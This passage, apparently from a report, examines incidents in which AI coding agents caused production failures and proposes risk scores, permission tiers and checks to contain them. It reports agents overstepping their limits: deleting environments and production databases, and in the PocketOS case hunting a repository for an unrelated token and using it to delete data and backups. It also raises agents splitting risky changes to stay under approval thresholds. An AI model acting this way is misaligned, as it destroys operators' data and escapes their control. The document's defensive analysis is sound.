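Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation matters most because it protects the production database even when the agent ignores an instruction.

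### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Unnamed Amazon employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). This reportedly took down AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, for 13 hours in part of mainland China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) adds that engineers had allegedly allowed Kiro to make the changes.

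Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a role had the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The company describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and says no customers asked about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false".

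The two accounts could both be true. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, so the agent may have chosen to delete the environment while the misconfigured role allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the role wouldn't explain why a person or an agent would choose to delete a working environment. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production.

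### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. On February 26, he was using Claude Code and Terraform to deploy changes to a website that shared infrastructure with the course platform. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent created duplicate objects by mistake and deleted the production database while trying to remove them.

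According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, an agent ran Terraform's destroy command after an outdated state file had been restored, and nobody stopped it. Unless someone limits its scope, this command deletes everything listed in the state file, not just duplicates. It reportedly deleted the network, servers, load balancers, database and automated snapshots.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes the loss of a database that held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev accepts responsibility for relying too heavily on an AI agent. Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan, which adds 10% to the bill, and AWS restored the database in about 24 hours.

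A review of the deletion plan would probably have prevented the loss, because a database doesn't belong on a list of recent duplicates. A policy rule that rejects any plan to delete a database would probably have prevented it too. The snapshots gave no protection because the same command could delete them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its team asked an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, to fix a minor problem in the staging environment, as reported in Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. IT Services Circle's *How an AI Agent Deleted a Company's Database in 9 Seconds* describes what followed:

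1. The agent ran into a credential error in staging.
2. Instead of stopping, it searched the code repository and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The token was meant only for managing web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a request to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway deleted the production database and the backups attached to it. The deletion took about nine seconds.

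The task was in staging, but the token also worked in production. According to Botcrawl, Railway should have prevented a token for managing domains from deleting data, and should have required more than one ordinary request to delete a production volume. PocketOS also had no separate backup from which it could recover quickly. An engineer could have prevented the whole sequence by keeping the token out of files that the agent could read.

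The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that full reconstruction was expected to take weeks. Railway later began delaying deletions to leave time to cancel mistaken requests.

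Headlines about this case quoted the agent's statement that it had guessed instead of verifying. Such statements are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates them afterwards in response to a question. The record of the agent's tool calls is much more useful.

### Other cases and what they leave out

Two other cases are less well documented. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted access, and backups restored only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that wiped a finished television season after someone gave it access to the server.

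Several of these losses would have been much harder to cause if the agent could only propose changes and separate software checked and applied them. A backup in a different account that the agent's credentials could not access would have limited the damage. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS needed help from their hosting companies after losing their own backups.

Reported incidents are a poor guide to which errors are most common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells a product for controlling agents, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. That count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of changes that went well. Deletions are also unusually easy to notice. If an agent installed version B of the firewall rule, there would be no outage, and the company might never learn that 65,280 extra addresses could reach its database.

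### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages. Some officials and experts blamed hurried fixes for security flaws, which AI had been finding faster than organisations could safely fix them. The public accounts include no report of an agent applying a faulty fix.

Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

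On November 17, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that organisations were under pressure to install fixes "often all at once" because of flaws discovered by AI. He said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems, not malicious activity". According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), he did not name the affected systems or establish a common cause.

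A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that badly applied patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a similar report in the Washington Sun. Three people familiar with private talks told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given Congress this explanation.

The institutions described their outages differently in public. The explanations below come from *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026), IANS, and *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026).

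| Outage | The institution's own explanation | Specific link to rushed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, from November 12 | A months-old server bug exposed by routine network changes | None reported |
| FAA, November 13 | Excess data flooded its network; a newly installed router is under investigation | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | "A software bug in an on-premise hardware system" | Warner's team |
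| NSA, reported November 17 | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance | Warner's team |

A rushed patch is a plausible explanation for two of the four outages, JPMorgan's and the NSA's. A patch can introduce or expose a bug, and organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance, so neither institution's explanation rules one out. But neither has publicly confirmed a link to a patch. There is little public support for this explanation in the other two cases. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and the FAA's investigation concerns equipment installed while replacing copper lines with fibre. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the incidents were related, though he acknowledged that companies' patches sometimes cause short-term disruption.

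Experts disagree about whether such outages count as failures. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blames implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, considers the disruption necessary to make software safer. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack rather than letting it collapse.

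Steinhauer's comparison is fair when attackers are likely to use a flaw before a normal rollout could finish. But Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, only 1,363, or 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. That share understates the danger, because some attacks go undetected and AI can help attackers exploit a new flaw quickly. Even so, it suggests that organisations could install many fixes in stages instead of all at once.

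### What surveys and telemetry measure

New Relic, Faros AI and Undo have each published data from many organisations. paddo summarises the figures from New Relic and Faros AI, and *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers Undo's report.

| Company and its business | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New Relic, monitoring software | Survey of 200 engineering leaders, June 2026 | 78% report more production incidents traceable to AI-written code |
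| Undo, debugging tools | Survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July and August 2026 | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months |
| Faros AI, analysis of engineering work | Activity records of 22,000 developers | Changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% |

All three companies sell products that become more attractive if AI-written code causes trouble. That is a reason to look closely at what they measured, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

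Undo's 81% is the share of organisations that had at least one incident, and it could result from a very low failure rate. If each organisation made 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and one change in 600 independently caused an incident, 81% of organisations would have at least one. A company making that many changes by hand would probably have incidents too, and the figure doesn't show how the two compare. The figure also depends on each leader's judgement of whether an incident was "linked" to AI.

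New Relic's respondents reported an increase in incidents, which is more informative, but they may be making more changes. If a team goes from 1,000 changes a year with ten incidents to 3,000 with 30, its incidents triple while its failure rate stays at 1%. The increase is important because customers suffer three times as many incidents, but it doesn't show that an AI-written change is more dangerous than a human-written one.

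In the same survey, 94% of leaders rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review. Both answers could be true if the number of changes increased, or if some code looks good to a reviewer but fails later, as version B of the firewall rule might. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't follow individual changes from review to production.

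Faros AI's data come from recorded activity, so they don't rely on anyone's memory or opinion. But a 31.3% rise in unreviewed changes is hard to interpret without the total number of merged changes. If that total rose by the same percentage, the unreviewed share stayed the same. Neither Faros AI nor New Relic matched reviewed changes to later failures, as paddo acknowledges, so their data can't show that less review caused more incidents.

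The leaders Undo surveyed also reported that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. Most of them (93%) said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem. These figures show that managers are concerned, but their estimates of how engineers spend the week may be well off.

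### Comparing agents with people

A common measure for such comparisons is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a problem needing repair. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, popularised it. The overall rate can mislead if agents and people handle different work, as in this invented example:

| Kind of change | Failures among people's changes | Failures among agents' changes |
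|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Large changes | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All changes | 455 of 10,000 (4.6%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) |

The agents fail twice as often as people on both kinds of work, but their overall failure rate is less than half that of people because they mostly make small edits. The bias can also make agents look worse than they are, if people keep the simple, familiar systems for themselves and give agents the old code that nobody understands.

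A fair comparison would work roughly as follows:

1. **Record the author.** Each change carries a label saying whether a person or an agent wrote it. Changes that both worked on form a separate group, since a person who corrects an agent's draft may prevent its failure.
2. **Compare similar work.** The operator assigns suitable requests at random to agents or people. If that isn't practical, the analysis compares changes of the same kind and size in the same system.
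3. **Apply the same checks.** Agents' and people's changes go through the same tests, review and rollout. Otherwise the result may reflect the checks and not the authors.
4. **Trace each failure.** For a fixed period after release, investigators match incidents to the changes that caused them, without knowing who wrote each change.
5. **Look for silent faults.** Both groups go through the same probes, such as a connection that the firewalls should refuse. Incident reports alone would miss an unwanted permission.

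The comparison should also include how severe the failures were. An agent that causes fewer incidents but occasionally deletes a database may be worse than a person who often makes small mistakes.

Such a study needs a large sample of changes. By the formula used earlier for canaries, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 changes in each group, and detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700. A large company could collect that many fairly quickly, but a small team could not.

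### Evidence of reliable use

Successful changes rarely make the news, so the public record makes agents look worse than they are. In June 2026, agents triggered over three million deployments a day on Vercel alone. Even if many damaging incidents go unreported, disasters like the one at PocketOS must be rare compared with all the changes agents make. But Vercel's total includes preview deployments and doesn't show how many deployments worked.

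Bloomberg's migration is more direct evidence that agents' work can be useful, because the people responsible for the code accepted hundreds of the changes the agents proposed. It doesn't show how often those changes later failed.

Stripe shows that a company can make frequent changes without frequent outages. According to paddo, its payments services stayed more than 99.999% reliable during the year of nearly 6,000 deployments described earlier, a level that allows only about five minutes of complete downtime a year. The figure doesn't show how many of the changes came from agents, so it is evidence for Stripe's release process rather than for the agents.

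## Deciding how much checking a change needs

AI agents have destroyed production databases by running commands that no check stopped. Running every check on every change would prevent most such losses, but it would also delay many harmless edits, and reviewers who see mostly harmless edits stop reading them closely. Operators therefore have to decide which checks each change needs.

### Scoring the risk of a change

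The decision depends on four properties of a change: its blast radius, whether the operator can undo it, how much it differs from changes that have worked before, and how well the existing checks cover what it touches. Bilal and colleagues combine three of them in a score:

Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Coverage refers only to the lines and behaviour that the change touches. A team may have thousands of tests but none that runs the line an agent just edited.

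The survey gives no values for the weights. Suppose an operator rates each property from 0 to 1 and chooses weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Change | Blast | Novelty | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise api-gateway from three copies to five | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Convert the rule lists on all 40 firewalls to a new format at once | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.79 |

Bilal and colleagues propose letting an agent carry out a change only if the change complies with policy, passes verification and scores no higher than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent could add the extra copies on its own, but a person would have to be involved in the conversion.

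The weights are a matter of judgement. Version A of the firewall rule, installed on all 40 devices, might rate 0.6 for blast, 0.1 for novelty and 0.9 for coverage. It then scores 0.35 and needs a person's approval. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead, it scores 0.20 and doesn't need approval. The other two changes stay on the same side of the threshold either way, so the choice of weights matters mostly for changes that score near the threshold. An operator can test a set of weights by scoring last year's changes and checking whether the ones that caused incidents score higher than the rest.

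The formula leaves out reversibility. Permanently deleting one former customer's records might rate 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.075, which is lower than the score for the extra copies even though nobody can undo the deletion. Elsewhere in the survey, Bilal and colleagues separate actions with a well-tested rollback from riskier ones, such as changes to a database's structure or permanent configuration edits. They say each organisation should write this division into its enforced policy rather than leave it to the agent's instructions. A simple version is to treat any change without a well-tested rollback as high-risk, whatever its score.

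Splitting up a change also lowers the score of each part. Version A on a single firewall scores about 0.075, which is a good reason to start with one firewall. But an agent could break a dangerous change into 40 pieces that each stay below the threshold, so the operator should score the whole request and limit how many changes an agent can make in an hour.

One possible set of tiers looks like this:

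| Tier | Example | Checks beforehand | Approval and rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Five copies of api-gateway | Policy rules, dry run, existing tests | Automatic; people review a sample later |
| Medium | Version A on 40 firewalls | The same, plus a verifier and a refusal test | A person approves the effect diff; one firewall goes first |
| High | Removing the old "phone" column | The same, plus a rehearsed undo and a tested backup | The system's owner approves and an engineer starts the change |

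### Four levels of permission

The operator also has to decide what the agent itself may do. Bilal and colleagues describe four levels, each with its own requirements:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence it must supply | Checks around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | A source for each observation | Removal of sensitive data, citation rules, rate limits |
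| Analyst | Also run diagnostic tools | A record of its queries, its competing explanations and its search for contradictions | Stop rules, escalation to a person, no unsupervised changes |
| Planner–executor | Also draft changes and apply them with approved tools | The diff, preconditions, a risk estimate and evidence that rollback is ready | Policy and invariant checks, approval, staged rollout |
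| Closed-loop controller | Monitor and act continuously within narrow limits | The condition that triggered each action, and evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, continuous monitoring, regular audits |

Each level also has a budget for tool calls, text, time and risk. The agent has to stop and either hand over to a person or roll back if the budget runs out, required evidence is missing, or its observations keep contradicting each other.

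The levels are a proposed design that the survey doesn't test. Its evidence is also weaker for agents with more authority. Of the eight read-only systems mentioned earlier, one was a copilot and seven were analysts, and six of them had connections to production. Researchers evaluated one of the five planner–executors on an operational case and the other four only in sandboxes, testbeds or similar settings. No system demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent checks. These numbers are small, and companies may run more capable systems without publishing about them.

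An agent can have different levels of permission for different kinds of work. It might restart failed services by itself, propose firewall rules for approval, and have read-only access to databases. Clean test runs justify more permission only for the kind of request tested.

The operator has to enforce these limits outside the model. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) argues that a component whose behavior varies can't be trusted to control another whose behavior also varies, and proposes enforcing permission tiers in ordinary code before the model runs. In the paper's sample of public repositories, fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. These figures are only rough, because the program that read the files was unreliable. An agent may also have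 limits that its configuration file doesn't mention, such as read-only credentials.

### How checks combine

Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong. A verifier misses 20% of the wrong ones, the tests miss 30% and a reviewer misses 50%. If the three miss different proposals independently, the share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through is

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

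At 50 changes a day, that is one faulty change about every 33 days.

Now suppose that half of the wrong proposals rest on an error that is also built into every check. For example, the agent, the person who wrote the tests and the reviewer may all have relied on the old network plan. The proposals in that half make up 1% of all proposals, and all of them get through. The other half adds 0.03%, so 1.03% of all proposals are wrong and go live, or about one every two days.

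A fourth check that misses only 10% of wrong proposals would reduce 0.06% to 0.006% in the first case. In the second case, it would reduce 1.03% only to 1.003% if it relied on the same plan. The operator would do much better to ask someone who runs the reporting service to confirm its address range before the agent starts. If that person caught 80% of the misreadings, the total would fall to 0.23%. The operator should therefore look first for an additional check that uses different information.

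Wrong rejections add up too. If each of three checks independently rejects 5% of good changes, together they reject 14%. With 49 good changes a day, someone would have to find out why about seven of them failed.

### Which checks catch the firewall errors

The firewall example shows how much individual checks vary in the errors they catch. Version B opens the database to too many addresses, and version C puts the permit line where it has no effect.

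| Check | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall's own syntax check | Missed | Missed |
| Verifier with the full requirement | Caught | Caught |
| Text diff | Caught if the reader notices "/16" | Caught if the reader notices the line's position |
| Effect diff | Caught if the reader compares it with the request | Caught if the reader compares it with the request |
| Policy rule that allows at most 256 addresses | Caught | Missed |
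| Connection test from 10.20.4.10 | Missed | Caught |
| Refusal test from 10.20.5.1 | Caught | Missed |
| Canary that watches only error rates | Missed | Missed |
| Comparison of the live rules with the approved file | Missed | Missed |
| Both connections repeated after the change | Caught | Caught |

Of the pairs of checks that catch both errors without relying on a careful reader, the connection and refusal tests take the least effort. They run in seconds but check only two addresses. Repeating them on the live system catches version B only after the database has been open for a while.

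Most of these results depend on the requirement being correct. If the approved list wrongly included 10.20.0.0/16, the verifier would pass version B. The policy rule would still block it, because the rule's limit of 256 addresses doesn't come from that list.

### The dispute over agents that act without approval

Boris Tane argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that agents should respond to incidents first, and he is building a company around the idea. Companies now set alert thresholds high to avoid waking on-call engineers too often. Tane says agents remove this constraint, since they could investigate thousands of weak signals, close the false alarms, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

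Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the company's build and test systems. When about 44 tests stopped running, an engineer asked Claude why, and Claude found that they had disappeared after someone turned on a feature flag that morning. This is one example from the company that sells Claude, and diagnosing missing tests is much less risky than changing a live service.

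In a reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to fix many incidents. But to do so they need permission to act on their own, and one day they will meet an incident too complex for them. Tane assumes that they will then page someone. Hochstein fears that they will first try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers would then have to untangle the original fault from the agents' actions, perhaps while the agents keep making changes.

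Hochstein argues more broadly that automation has to be more complex to handle more situations, which makes its failures harder to understand. Hochstein cites the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents as examples of complex control systems behaving unexpectedly, and also cites a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would. Hochstein doesn't expect better models to be easier to predict. The scenario is a forecast, and the post includes no case of an operations agent causing it.

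Tane and Hochstein disagree less than they seem to. In most of Tane's account, an investigation ends with a pull request that an engineer accepts or refuses, and Hochstein's warning hardly applies to that. It does apply to the other outcome Tane allows, in which automation makes the fix directly. Whether that is safe depends largely on whether an agent can tell when it can't solve a problem, and agents' confidence was an unreliable guide in the Princeton tests described earlier.

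An operator who wants unattended repairs shouldn't let the agent decide when to page someone. Ordinary software can page an engineer after the first failed repair or a fixed number of minutes, and can withdraw the agent's write access at the same time so that the two don't work against each other. Tane also suggests that a team start cautiously by giving an agent read access, having it investigate the team's noisiest alert for two weeks, and counting how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent missed.

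### What network operators accept and what they allow

Companies that sell network or monitoring products paid for much of the survey evidence. According to Antipov, Cisco commissioned the research firm Omdia to run the survey described in Desmond's *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (2026). The survey in Kobie's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (2026) came from Riverbed, which sells monitoring software. The figures in Nispel's *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* appear to come from *State of AI for Networking 2026*, the annual survey by Nispel's employer, Extreme Networks.

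The market research firm IDC published a survey, which IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders* summarises. The Network Automation Forum also ran one, and Lefner reports the results in *Why Network Leaders Aren't Ready to Hand the Keys to AI Agents*, a post for Gluware, which sells network automation.

| Paid for or run by | Who answered | What they say they accept or want | What they report doing |
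|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1,000 IT and network leaders | 56% accept a large role for AI with human approval, and another 24% with no oversight | 51% use agents to take corrective action |
| Riverbed | IT managers and technology leaders | 90% want to move towards autonomous operations within two years | 77% hesitate to let AI decide without approval |
| Extreme Networks | 200 senior executives | 89% would trust agents with narrow actions, 10% with fully autonomous decisions | – |
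| IDC | Over 500 network executives and experts | 46% prefer AI that both decides and acts | – |
| Network Automation Forum (2025) | 681 people | – | 1.5% have fully autonomous repair |

Cisco's headline figure of 80% who are comfortable with a "high or fully autonomous role" combines the first two groups in its row, and most of those people want to approve each action. The Cisco and Extreme Networks surveys had fairly similar results. In each, more than 80% would let agents make some limited changes alone, while only 10 to 24% would accept full autonomy. IDC's 46% is higher, possibly because it asked what people prefer rather than what they would allow today.

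The figures for actual use are harder to reconcile. Desmond gives 51% as a share of all respondents, but Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) describes it as a share of organisations that use AI. Since about three-quarters of respondents use AI in network operations, the share of all respondents may be nearer 38%. Many of the agents these organisations use may also need approval before they act. The forum's 1.5% counts only fully autonomous repairs and is a year older.

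Recent reports suggest that most agents still work under supervision. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) says that agents mainly advise network teams, although autonomous systems are gaining ground. In a survey by Dynatrace, a monitoring company, people verified 69% of agents' decisions, and 45% of respondents had difficulty defining when an agent needs approval.

Most of these surveys asked managers, who may be more optimistic than the people who run the systems. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that technical specialists in Riverbed's survey favoured supervision more than leaders did. In the same survey, 51% said they did not have enough oversight of how reliably their agents perform. Riverbed sells monitoring and so benefits from that finding, but it is also a good reason for those organisations to keep having people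 approve changes.

### The cost of checking

Computing is often the cheapest part of checking a change. At the nine cents per model review mentioned earlier, reviewing 50 changes a day costs under five dollars, while a person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than eight hours. Large test suites and copies of the production system cost more, but an operator can run them without using much of anyone's time.

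Delay is more serious during an incident. Cisco, which sells products meant to reduce these figures, reports that network problems take an average of 88 hours to resolve, with a median of 12.5 hours, and that teams close 46% of alerts without investigating them. But teams spend much of that time finding the cause, which an agent with only read access could help with.

An operator can estimate whether a check is worth the wait by comparing two amounts:

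damage avoided = chance the fix is wrong × share of wrong fixes the check catches × damage from a wrong fix

cost of waiting = hours of delay × cost per hour

Suppose a check takes two hours and catches 80% of wrong fixes, and that 5% of fixes are wrong. The amounts below are invented:

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Damage avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine change; waiting costs $100 an hour, a wrong change $100,000 | $200 | $4,000 | Check first |
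| Outage costing $10,000 an hour; a wrong fix costs $100,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | Apply the fix now |
| Same outage; a wrong fix could destroy data worth $1 million | $20,000 | $40,000 | Check first |

An emergency can justify skipping a slow check, but much less often when the fix could do permanent damage. It rarely justifies skipping policy rules, a dry run, or the connection and refusal tests, because these usually take only seconds or minutes. The operator can apply the fix to one machine, wait a few minutes before applying it to the rest, and finish the full review afterwards.

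How much checking a change needs also depends on the kind of fix. Bilal and colleagues consider it generally low-risk to redirect traffic away from a failed front-end server that stores no data. Changing which copy of a database accepts writes is riskier because it can lose recent writes or put them in the wrong order.

The expected harm from leaving a security flaw unfixed for an hour is the chance of an attack in that hour multiplied by the damage it would do. The operator should define a procedure for emergency fixes in advance and let only a person invoke it, since an agent that could declare an emergency could skip the slow checks whenever they hindered its work.
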